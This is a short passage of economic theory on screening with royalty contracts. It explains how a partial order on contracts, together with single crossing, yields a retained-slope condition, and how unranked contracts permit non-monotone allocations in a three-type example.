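If every pair of allocations can be ranked and single crossing is strict, the seller can implement only monotone allocations. But the main theorem also allows allocations that can't all be ranked, as is natural for royalties. We can call one contract larger than another only if it gives the buyer at least as large a stake in every dollar. Higher types are more likely to earn each dollar, so they gain more from moving to a larger contract, and single crossing holds. The theorem then implies the retained-slope condition.

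In this order, neither contract in the three-type example is larger than the other, because the buyer keeps the first million under A and the second under B. Single crossing doesn't restrict how different types compare two unranked contracts, so the seller can sell A to the middle type and B to the types on either side.
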